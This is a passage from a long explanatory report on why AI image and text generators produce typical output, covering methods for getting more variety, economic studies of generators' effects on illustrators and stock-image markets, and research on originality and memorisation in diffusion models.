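Fixing the layout or the subject still leaves room for variety elsewhere. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* also tested a FLUX model that follows a depth map, an image recording how far each point is from the viewer. The layout stayed fixed, but feature self-guidance varied the textures and backgrounds, raising the average distance between the pictures from 0.43 to 0.52. With reference photographs of a subject, such as a particular dog, it rose from 0.45 to 0.57. The match with the prompt hardly changed in either test.

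Fine-tuning on an artist's own work goes further, because it changes what the model produces by default. The closest evidence comes from writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 trained writers with language models. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a master's degree in creative writing, and many had published in literary magazines. Each task was to write 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, given 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. The writers had no time limit.

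GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also bought their e-books and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, leaving out the passage it had to imitate. The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which came from AI, and never judged their own. A separate group of 131 lay readers also judged the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which most judges preferred the AI passage.

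| Judges and question | Model with prompt only | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: better writing | 17% | 62% |
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 28% | 81% |
| Lay readers: better writing | 56% | 69% |
| Lay readers: closer to the author's style | 47% | 80% |

The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages to those from a prompted model, but clearly preferred the fine-tuned model's passages to the human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which the writers had recognised AI prose. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because the fine-tuning test covered fewer authors and only one model. Newer models might also do better with the prompt alone. The people who wrote the human passages were imitating other authors, so the test didn't compare the models with anyone writing in their own voice.

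The study measured preference and didn't test whether a fine-tuned model's passages varied. A model fine-tuned on one novelist still produces typical output, but it is typical of that novelist. An illustrator who fine-tuned a generator on their own portfolio could expect pictures that differ from most AI images but look much like one another. Zhou and Lee suspected that style-tuned models were one reason artists who adopted AI made less visually novel work. People routinely fine-tune image generators on a few dozen pictures or fewer, so an illustrator doesn't need a large portfolio, but does need a settled style, which a new graduate may not have yet.

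### Less typical text and ideas

Illustrators who use a language model to suggest concepts face the same sameness in text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people whose ratings developers use in preference tuning. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the answer that an untuned model was likelier to write more helpful. If this bias has strength α, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model, the ideal tuned model follows this rule among equally good answers:

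new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power is 2, so a plot that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the prompt. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. They reason that a tuned model tends to give the most typical answer to any request, and that the most typical answer to a request for a range of stories is a varied set. When they asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three in a row about a woman named Elara who vanishes from her side of the bed. The new prompt produced a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind the turntables.

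Asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting across poems, stories and jokes. Much of the benefit can come from requesting several answers at once. When people rated how different two jokes were on a four-point scale, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and a list with probabilities 3.01. For stories, the plain list scored 2.76, barely above ordinary prompting at 2.74, while the list with probabilities scored 3.06. Both kinds of list reduced quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and letting the model reason first could make up the loss.

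*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many possible answers, asking for answers with probabilities worked about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 89.8 per cent of the possible answers and the version with probabilities covered 84.3 per cent. Probabilities still seem worth adding for stories and poems, but a plain list is a sensible start. Another option is to change the language in which the model reasons. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) found that combining answers from several reasoning languages widens the range further.

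*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) steers a model away from its usual output more directly. Its Semantic Repulsion Technique collects 12 answers to the user's prompt, averages their embeddings to find the centre of the model's usual output, and lists recurring phrases. It shows the answers on a map with the crowded area highlighted, and the user moves a slider to set how far the next text should be from the centre. The program then subtracts a smaller model's word predictions from a larger model's, which suppresses words that are likely under both. It also penalises the recurring phrases and blocks words that are very unlikely under the larger model. Without fluency checks, the subtraction produced near-gibberish.

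The paper's summary says the technique increased "semantic diversity" by 85 to 167 per cent. Those figures measure distance from the centre, and the spread among the new texts grew much less. In creative writing, the distance rose from 0.27 to 0.50, an increase of 85 per cent, while the spread rose from 0.40 to 0.49. A second experiment tried five strengths, including two beyond the slider's maximum of 1.5. These are its results for creative writing:

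| Strength | Distance from the usual answer | Spread among the new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

At the highest strength, the texts were still far from the usual answer but almost as similar to one another as at the start, so they seem to have converged on a different kind of answer. This pattern didn't appear in the brainstorming or technical tasks, so it may be specific to stories or partly chance. Stronger settings also made the creative texts less relevant to the prompt.

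Sixteen people, most of them daily users of AI, compared the results. Scoring out of 5, they rated the technique's strong setting above ordinary output for usefulness (3.60 against 3.10) and coherence (3.92 against 3.48). They also rated it higher for originality (3.40 against 2.85), but that difference could have been chance. Before anyone explained the map, six of the 16 thought the yellow area showed the best answers, and only four understood that it showed the most common ones.

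### One brief, step by step

An illustrator can combine these methods, for example to try to make the cover for the book of sea stories with a generator without ending up with the white tower.

The illustrator first requests forty roughs from the five-word prompt. Perhaps 26 show a tower and a wave, eight show a ship heading for the light, and six show something else. Looking at all forty lets the illustrator decide when to stop, whereas a client in a hurry stops at the first acceptable picture. The roughs also show what other people's covers will probably look like.

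Next, the illustrator discards all the towers and ships, even the handsome ones, and so regains control of the subject. Most of the six remaining images are muddled. One shows a keeper's hand against a window. It is badly drawn, but the idea suits a story in the book about a man who can see a wreck but can't reach it.

The illustrator then gathers references from outside the generator, such as photographs taken at a disused lighthouse and a picture of their own hand pressed against a wet bathroom window. These determine the details of the glass, the window catch and the sleeve. Without them, the generator would fill in those details from whatever is most common in its training pictures, as other generators did when they produced wooden tables and perched birds.

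Next, the illustrator sketches the composition in pencil thumbnails. In the chosen one, the viewer is outside in the rain, looking up at the hand, and dark glass fills the top third to leave room for the title. The illustrator, rather than the model, has now decided the viewpoint, cropping and balance of the page, which are hard to control through words.

The illustrator generates the picture only now, using the sketch and the photographs, and requests eight versions that differ in the light and the rain. The illustrator decides what may vary and leaves the other surface details to the generator. Typical rain is fine here because people won't buy the book for its rain.

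Finally, the illustrator picks one version, redraws the fingers, removes a second window catch that the generator added, and replaces the smooth finish with their own line. The marks on the page are then the illustrator's own, and those marks are much of what a client recognises as their style. The writers in Jo and Raghavan's study also recovered much of their variety at this stage, by editing the AI's text themselves.

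By then the illustrator has done the research, chosen the idea and composed the picture, as in an ordinary commission. The generator has saved some sketching at the start and some hours of painting wet glass. A client who can't draw could do the first three steps but would then have to go back to describing the picture in words.

### Whether better prompting is enough

One participant in Khan and Wester's study argued that good prompting overcomes the sameness, and some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu, a family of language models, before and after preference tuning. With ordinary prompts, the tuned model kept 24 per cent of the untuned model's variety in poems. When prompted for several poems with their probabilities, it kept 67 per cent. Much of the range therefore survives tuning, and users can reach it through prompting alone.

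Prompting a model to avoid its most typical result helps less when everyone uses the same prompt. Suppose a generator makes five kinds of lighthouse cover, with chances of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. Two clients who type the same words will get the same kind about 42 per cent of the time. If both add "no white towers" to rule out the most common kind, the chances of the other four rise proportionally to 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent. This mostly replaces one common cover with another, so the clients still match about 34 per cent of the time.

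Requesting one of each kind would work better, because the two clients would match only 20 per cent of the time if they chose at random. But clients don't choose at random. If both pick the one that looks most like a book cover, they may end up with the white tower again. Another of Khan and Wester's participants raised this problem, asking whether relying on AI to avoid the consensus would eventually "reach saturation".

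Private material avoids much of this problem, since two clients are unlikely to have the same pencil sketch or the same photograph of a hand. It doesn't help anyone recognise a good idea, though, and unusual work is easy to mistake for bad work. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences. Training helps, as the writers agreed with one another far more often than the lay readers did. Even so, after learning which passages were AI's, one of the writers worried about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". An illustrator sorting quickly through forty roughs could make the same mistake and reject an unusual drawing because it looks badly drawn.

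## What cheap images do to illustrators and to the range of work on sale

An illustrator who avoids the white tower still has to sell the cover in a market where anyone can make a passable one for a few cents. Cheap production can widen the range of pictures on sale, because some pictures that weren't worth making before now are. It can also drive out illustrators whose work would have been different, or make their work hard to find among near-copies. Economists have looked for these effects on a stock-image site, an illustration community and a commissioning platform, though most of their data comes from before 2025.

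### Entry, choice and clutter

When a product becomes cheaper to make, more people start making it, which economists call entry. Buyers gain a wider choice but have to search through it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, model this as a series of decisions. Artists decide whether to offer a picture on a site and whether to make it with AI. Buyers decide whether to visit the site. Each visitor looks at one picture at random and buys it if it suits them. More buyers visit when the site has more pictures and when more of the pictures suit them.

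Suppose a site has 100 pictures by human illustrators, each of which would suit a quarter of the buyers who looked at it. AI users then add 200 pictures. The visitor numbers below are invented.

| | Before AI | AI pictures as good as human ones | AI pictures that suit 5% of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on the site | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Buyers who visit | 400 | 800 | 500 |
| Total sales | 100 | 200 | 58 |
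| Sales per human-made picture | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

If the AI pictures are good, the site sells twice as many pictures. If they are poor, the larger catalogue still attracts some extra visitors, but most of them land on a picture they don't want, and sales fall by 42 per cent. Economists call this congestion. Human illustrators sell less in both cases. Crowd-out, a fall in human-made production or sales caused by AI-made work entering the same market, can therefore happen even when the AI pictures are good. In this example, illustrators would sell as much as before only if the new pictures tripled the number of visitors.

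Many stock sites charge the same for every picture. Where prices can move, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts that a flood of AI pictures will lower them and make searching harder. It also predicts a gap in the middle of the market. AI can produce work up to a certain quality very cheaply, so an illustrator whose work is only slightly better will struggle to charge enough to cover the extra time. If a publisher can generate a cover it values at £200 for almost nothing, it won't pay £300 for one it values at £250. The illustrator would have to become much better, use AI or leave the market.

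### A stock site opens some of its markets to AI

Goldberg and Lam studied one of the largest stock-image sites, which they don't name. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Because of copyright concerns, the site banned AI-generated images of real brands, so AI users could compete for buyers searching for "tennis ball" but not "Starbucks". Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow search terms, 395 of them brand names, and treated each term as a small market.

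They then compared changes in the open markets with changes in the closed ones over the same months. For example, if monthly uploads had grown 2.4-fold in the open markets and 1.2-fold in the closed ones, they would have attributed a doubling to AI. Goldberg (2026) gave newer estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, for a talk at Northwestern University in May.

| Change in the open markets | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
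|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column shows the paper's regression coefficients converted to percentages. The 78 per cent for images and 39 per cent for sales in the paper's introduction are the unconverted coefficients.

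Both sets of estimates resemble the invented case in which the AI pictures are good. The site sold more, and artists who worked without AI sold less. Their sales fell by more than their output, which suggests that buyers were choosing AI images instead. Artists on this site receive a third of the price, so when a buyer pays $30 a month for ten pictures, each picture earns its artist about $1. At that rate, artists can make up for lost sales mainly by uploading more pictures, which is much easier with a generator.

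The artists who left tended to be those whose work was less likely to sell. Goldberg estimates that the average quality of non-AI images rose by 2 per cent. In the 2025 paper, Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program trained on pictures from before the policy to predict which would sell, so the measure favours pictures like those that sold in the past. An odd picture that one buyer would have loved could score badly. Sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer people. By a standard concentration index, a typical market went from the equivalent of about seven equal sellers to about five.

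The number of new images rose by about 160 per cent in small markets and 85 per cent in larger ones. Output without AI fell by 13 per cent in small markets and 25 per cent in larger ones. The 13 per cent fall doesn't support the claim in Goldberg and Lam's introduction that niche markets tipped almost completely to AI. Human artists also fared slightly better in markets for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release for any human likeness, and an AI user may find it hard to show that an invented face isn't a real person's.

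Some artists may have moved from the open markets to the closed ones, which would make the losses look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam tested this by giving more weight to closed markets that were unlike the open ones. The fall in non-AI images shrank to 13 per cent and the fall in artists to 17 per cent. The losses could instead look smaller than they were if some sellers passed off AI images as their own work, although the site suspends the accounts of those it catches.

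### More range and more crowding

Goldberg and Lam write in their introduction that variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent. Their tables show changes a tenth as large, so the introduction probably has a misplaced decimal point. The average similarity between a market's new pictures and the centre of its older ones fell by 0.023 from 0.66, or about 3.5 per cent. Their two other distance measures changed by 2.8 and 3.5 per cent.

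Those figures measure novelty, but novel pictures can still resemble each other, as the generator's glowing skies did in the example of the eight book covers. Goldberg and Lam plotted the stock images from a few randomly chosen markets and found that AI images mostly appeared in areas that had been empty, then clustered there, while new human-made pictures tended to fill gaps among the old ones. Goldberg's 2026 summary also describes AI images as heavily concentrated and other artists as moving into niches.

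Another measure in the 2025 paper, meant to capture variety itself, rose by about 6 per cent. It is the standard deviation of the pictures' distances from the market's old centre, and it can rise even when many of the new pictures are alike. Suppose a market has ten photographs, five at a distance of 0.2 and five at 0.4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. If someone then uploads ten identical AI images at a distance of 0.6, the standard deviation rises to 0.17, although buyers have gained only one new picture.

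The two findings are therefore compatible. In a market for pictures of stormy lighthouses, AI users might add 150 images of towers under glowing skies, which no photographer had offered. Buyers would have a new kind of picture to choose from, but the 150 images would offer little more choice than the first ten. Photographers who can't compete with them might turn to lamp mechanisms and keepers' logbooks. These niches may replace only part of what the market lost, since in the 2025 estimates the non-AI pictures became about 4 per cent less varied, probably because so many artists had left.

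Buyers purchased many more pictures at unchanged prices, so the new pictures had some value to them. But the site mainly gained volume, since the number of new images more than doubled while the measures of range changed by a few per cent.

### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is free to view, so illustrators there compete for attention, which they turn into income through subscriptions, commissions and book sales. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which specialised in the site's anime and manga styles. By November, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. NovelAI could draw a striking single picture, but it couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

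Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of AI, comparing about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Over the next six months, illustrators posted 10.1 per cent less than if they had followed the comic artists' trend. Illustrators who used their posts to sell things cut back by 14.3 per cent and the others by 9.4 per cent. The most prolific 1 per cent cut back by about 15 per cent, while the least prolific half posted about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced illustrators with sketches and details.

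Each illustration also received about 30 per cent fewer bookmarks, relative to comics. In their first few months online, AI illustrations averaged 63 new bookmarks a month and human-made ones 75. But there were a great many AI illustrations, because new AI users posted about 15 a month, while established illustrators posted fewer than two. Only about one in 200 established illustrators switched to posting mostly AI work, and people who joined after the launch made about nine-tenths of the AI pictures.

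Competition from AI varied with the characters an illustrator drew. Bookmarks fell most for illustrations of franchises that attracted many AI pictures, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*. Uploads followed the same pattern, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

This comparison assumes that AI did not affect comic artists. If they also lost readers to AI, illustrators lost more than the estimates show. The data also end in March 2023. Current generators keep a character far more consistent from scene to scene than earlier ones did, so comic artists have probably lost much of their protection from AI competition.

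### Reactions to a site's AI policy

Some artists become less active because of how they expect AI to affect them. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art sites. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated artwork. The researchers conclude that creators reacted more to what each policy implied about their future on the site than to the generator or the enforcement of the ban. In their posts, creators worried about being replaced, about low quality and about copyright. Artists on the stock site also reacted before its new policy began, uploading about 14 per cent fewer non-AI images in the six months between its announcement and its start.

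Artists who upload less to one site aren't necessarily making fewer pictures. On Lofter, creators who also posted on other sites cut back more than the rest, so some of their work may have gone elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' results are harder to explain by artists' feelings alone, because viewers' bookmarks also fell, most of all where AI pictures were most common.

### Cheaper commissions and more of them

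An earlier study found that the same generator benefited artists. Days after NovelAI's launch, hackers leaked its model, and it spread quickly in China, where people had little access to such tools. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, analysed 197,068 orders from a Chinese platform where customers commission artists. They compared orders for anime character paintings with orders for wallpapers, which the leaked model wasn't designed to make.

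They report that the average price of a character painting fell by 64 per cent, while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 0.36 of the price would bring in 20 per cent less revenue. The figures fit together if they are log coefficients that were not converted to percentages, like those in Goldberg and Lam's introduction. In that case the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

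Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, while the price and number of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. So the average price probably fell partly because the platform took on many small jobs, not only because artists accepted less for the same work. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders. Zhang and colleagues advise these artists to welcome AI.

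That advice depends on how long each order takes, which the study didn't measure. If the price halves, an artist has to complete twice as many orders to earn the same, and earns more per hour only if each order takes less than half as long. The data also end in February 2023, when many customers would still have needed someone else to run the software, whereas today they can make a character portrait themselves.

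The two studies differ mainly in who could benefit from the generator. Established artists on the commissioning platform could use it to fill more orders. Almost no established artists on Pixiv used it, and newcomers used it to compete with them for the same viewers.

### What illustrators earn

The main recent source on earnings is a survey of 549 British illustrators by the Association of Illustrators, reported in detail in the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Forty-six per cent had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. Among those who could estimate their losses, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year and almost a quarter had lost at least £10,000. Sixty per cent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

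Many illustrators who kept their commissions found that the work had changed. Sixty-two per cent had received AI-generated images in a brief or on a mood board, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Thirty-one per cent had been pressed to accept lower fees, and 27 per cent to work to shorter deadlines. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comic artists had also lost jobs, and that clients had hired some of them to redraw or refine AI art.

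Redrawing work also affects the range of pictures on sale, because the client has already settled the idea, and often the composition, by choosing a generated picture. The illustrator can correct the hands and draw in their own style, but the published picture keeps the idea the client chose.

The survey probably overstates how many illustrators have lost work. Its invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, lists changing briefs, reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation, then asks for evidence to present to decision-makers. An illustrator who has lost a client to AI has more reason to answer than one who hasn't. If those who had lost work were three times as likely to reply, the 46 per cent of respondents who reported losing work would correspond to about 22 per cent of all illustrators. The same adjustment would reduce the 2025 figure to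 about 14 per cent. A constant bias would therefore not explain the rise, but a change in who replied could.

More than half of the respondents said their illustration income had fallen over the past year, and 22 per cent said it had fallen by more than half. The association warns against blaming all of this on AI, because the economy is weak and clients have been squeezing creative budgets for years.

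Other surveys also suggest that losing work to AI doesn't always mean losing income. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey of a British photographers' association, to which about 600 of some 3,000 members replied. Although 58 per cent had lost work to AI, respondents reported a 10 per cent rise in income over the year. Illustrators were doing less well even before the latest survey. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports declining income growth among 1,500 illustrators worldwide. The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* covers an earlier survey of Society of Authors members, in which a quarter of illustrators had lost work to AI. The surveys reached different people, so the rise from a quarter to 46 per cent isn't a reliable trend.

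Official statistics and large household surveys don't depend on which artists choose to reply. Makridis used them to compare artistic occupations where language models could help with many tasks to those where they could help with few. After late 2022, earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't fall noticeably relative to the others. Some estimates showed weaker employment growth, but others did not. Working hours changed more clearly than pay, and one explanation Makridis offers is that artists now do more rounds of work for the same money.

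These averages cover every artistic occupation, so they can hide a bad year for illustrators. The exposure measure is also about language models, so it may rank illustrators as less exposed than copywriters even though image generators compete directly with illustrators. Payroll records leave out freelancers, although the household surveys include them. Makridis expects contracts and hiring to change before wages do, and illustrators report their losses in contracts and hiring. The evidence suggests that AI is taking commissions from a substantial minority of illustrators, without a general collapse in artists' pay.

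### Fewer new works to learn from

Crowding out artists could eventually make the generators worse too, because they learn from human-made pictures. Goldberg and Lam raise this concern about the stock site, where the remaining artists might produce too little new work to train future models. In the earlier calculation with a generator that halves the variance, about two-thirds of the original variance remained when each round of training added equal numbers of fresh photographs and generated pictures.

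Goldberg's 2026 estimates imply a less favourable mix. For every 100 pictures that artists would have uploaded without AI, the site now receives 236, of which about 85 are human-made. With that mix, the variance would level off at about 53 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent if artists had kept uploading 100. Most of the extra loss therefore comes from the volume of AI pictures, and only about four points from artists cutting back. A developer could avoid the problem by training only on the human-made pictures, which is easy on a site that requires labels but hard on the open web.

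The number of non-AI artists fell by 29 per cent, but the number of pictures they uploaded fell by only 15 per cent, so the average number of pictures per artist rose by about 20 per cent. A future generator trained on these pictures would learn from fewer people's styles and subjects.

In the photographers' survey, the number of pictures visible on members' websites also fell by 46 per cent. Their association attributes this mostly to fear that AI companies will copy the pictures. Taking them down keeps them out of training data but hides them from clients and other photographers.

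Individual sellers have little reason to keep the range of work on sale from narrowing. A stock artist who switches to AI uploads more pictures and bears almost none of the harm from a narrower catalogue, much like the writers who took similar story ideas from GPT-4. Buyers could change that if enough of them paid extra for human-made work.

The effect on new illustrators may take longer to appear. The least prolific half of Pixiv's illustrators posted more after NovelAI arrived, so the early evidence doesn't show beginners giving up drawing. But most people on Pixiv post without pay. Illustrators usually need paid jobs to spend years developing a style, and small, cheap commissions are the easiest for clients to replace with generated pictures.

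## Can a model trained on existing work produce something original?

The studies of stock and art sites measured how much new pictures differed from older ones, but difference alone is not an achievement. Marion and Wu (2026) note in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a generator producing pure noise would have perfect novelty, although nobody would want the pictures. Critics who call generated pictures unoriginal have a different complaint, which is that a program that learned everything from other people's work has nothing of its own to add.

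### Is the output derivative by construction?

Heydon (2026), in *The AI Artist Paradox*, describes a common view that the output of image generators is "derivative by definition" because they work directly from earlier art. Generators do compute their pictures from existing works, plus a prompt and some random noise, so the pictures are derivative in the sense that earlier works are among their causes. Every painting by someone who has looked at paintings is derivative in that sense too. In the damaging sense, a derivative work adds nothing of interest to its sources, and having earlier works among its causes doesn't make a picture derivative in that way.

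What counts as adding something? Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes three ways of doing it:

- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London who kept newts, with a newt's crest and tail. The combination needs some intelligible link, or it is like shaking marbles in a bag.
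- **Exploring** finds something that an existing style always allowed but nobody had noticed, as when a street artist discovers a better way to catch a smile.
- **Transforming** changes the rules of the style, so that ideas that were impossible before become possible.

Human artists also learn from others. Boden says people normally pick up a style from their culture or peer group, and that no one person invents it. If learning from others made work unoriginal, people couldn't explore a style creatively either.

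Transforming is the hardest kind of originality for a generator. One trained only on pictures painted before 1900 could probably paint an English harbour in the manner of a Japanese print, which is combining, but it would be unlikely to arrive at Cubism. If a stray sample did break a face into overlapping planes, a reward model trained on the votes of people in 1900 would probably give it a low score. This limit comes from how developers train and tune generators. Learning from existing work doesn't in itself rule out any of the three kinds.

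Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who had never read *Macbeth* and compared sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve would deserve credit for the idea, although Shakespeare had it first. A generator would not deserve the same credit if *Macbeth* was in its training data. So it matters whether generators make new pictures or reproduce the ones they trained on.

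### How diffusion models make new pictures

In theory, a perfectly trained diffusion model could only copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Training teaches the model to guess the clean picture behind a noisy one, and the only right answers are the training pictures. In the example with two portraits, almost every canvas ended at −3 or +3, the two numbers already in the data. With real photographs, each canvas would end as one of the training photographs.

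Image generators produce new pictures because they fall short of their training goal. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional models, which process a picture through small windows, and found two limits that cause the shortfall. Each pixel responds only to the pixels around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. Each patch therefore moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any part of any training picture. Neighbouring patches can match different training pictures, so the result is what Kamb and Ganguli call a patch mosaic.

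The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A model without the two limits would return only those two pictures. With both limits and a window of three pixels by three, it can return any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own window. In a one-dimensional version, a ring of pixels with a window of three, every pixel needs at least one neighbour of its own colour. A ring of ten pixels allows 122 patterns, and a ring of 100 allows nearly 800 billion billion.

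Kamb and Ganguli then gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained models, and compared the resulting pictures one by one. The formula typically accounted for roughly 90 to 96 per cent of the variation in the trained models' pictures. It also reproduced their mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, each pixel depends only on a window less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

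The pictures were tiny, and the models had no attention, a component that lets each part of a picture draw on all the others and that commercial generators generally use. On one small model with attention, the formula accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 48 per cent for a theory of pure copying. That model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic.

This disproves the claim that a generator can only return its training pictures. Patches a few pixels wide are more like words than quotations, so building a picture from other people's patches doesn't by itself make it derivative, just as using words from the dictionary doesn't make a novel derivative. Boden's remark about marbles is a better objection. The patches join because they fit locally, which gives the combination no point. If a picture of a keeper's hand against a window has a point, the mosaic process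 doesn't explain it.

### Pictures that come out whole

Image generators sometimes copy pictures from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. They looked for captions that gave at least ten near-identical results, a sign of copying because independent samples should differ. They found 94 copies by a strict pixel test and 109 by eye. One was almost identical to the Wikipedia portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz.

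The test found copies for about one caption in 3,200, among the pictures most at risk of being copied, so an ordinary user would see a copy far less often. The test was also narrow. It didn't count a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, because the portrait matched no single photograph.

Copying is rare mainly because developers stop training in time. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* shows that a model first learns to make good pictures and only later begins to copy. Marion and Wu consider the matter largely settled, because the training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. Removing duplicate training pictures also helps. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), whole-picture copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers did this.

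*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) shows that a model can store more than ordinary use reveals. The researchers partly covered a picture with noise, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it, and repeated the cycle up to 10,000 times without a prompt. The picture kept changing until it reached one that the model rebuilt every time. One run stayed on a room with a yellow chair for over 2,000 cycles, then settled on a white couch below some paintings. Both rooms came from online shops that paste different artworks onto the same background. Other runs produced stock photographs and brand watermarks. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, so newer models may hold fewer such pictures.

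Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't completely prevent copying. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings of symbols, built from smaller parts, some much more common than others. The models copied the strings made of common parts first. At an early stage of copying, they also used the common parts too often, which the researchers identify with the blandness people call "slop". The researchers saw the same pattern in models trained on images. If it holds for commercial generators, an illustrator with a popular style is at more risk of being copied than one with an unusual style, and copying and typical-looking output partly share a cause.

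A model can also copy someone else's character design in a picture that is otherwise new. The developers of CommonCanvas-XL-C trained it only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, but *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows the model drawing recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader at strong guidance settings. Photographs of fans in costume may have been enough for it to learn the characters.

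Fine-tuning probably carries the greatest risk of copying, because a model can quickly memorise a few dozen pictures. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the add-ons people use for fine-tuning copy more as they get larger, and that copying part of a picture is harder to detect than copying all of it. An illustrator therefore has more reason to worry about a client who fine-tunes a generator on the illustrator's portfolio than about one who uses the standard version.

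### Steyerl's "mean images"

In her essay "Mean Images", the artist and film-maker Hito Steyerl makes an objection that would stand even if generators never copied anything. The essay first appeared in *New Left Review* in 2023, according to The Baffler (2025). Steyerl's later collection *Medium Hot* reprints it.

Nguyen, in *Hito Steyerl's 'Medium Hot'*, summarises Steyerl's argument that image generators learn what is probable from a large but incomplete collection of pictures, so their output is an average composite. Because the collection carries society's biases, the output does too. On this view, a program that looks only for existing patterns also can't capture anything that nobody knows yet. Smith-Laing (2025), in *Can art survive the AI juggernaut?*, describes an unflattering portrait of Steyerl, made with Stable Diffusion, as a "mean image" in the widest sense of the phrase, both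 average and unkind.

A generated picture is a sample, not a literal average of existing work, but the claim that generators favour the average has good support. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* describes two models trained in the same way on separate sets of 2,048 face photographs. Early on, the models made nearly identical pictures, and they diverged only when each began copying its own set. Before then, both apparently drew on what the faces had in common. In *Hito Steyerl on How It Uses Us* (Bauman, 2025), Steyerl guessed that different models converge because they all train on the same internet material. The experiment is compatible with that guess, since both sets of photographs came from one collection.

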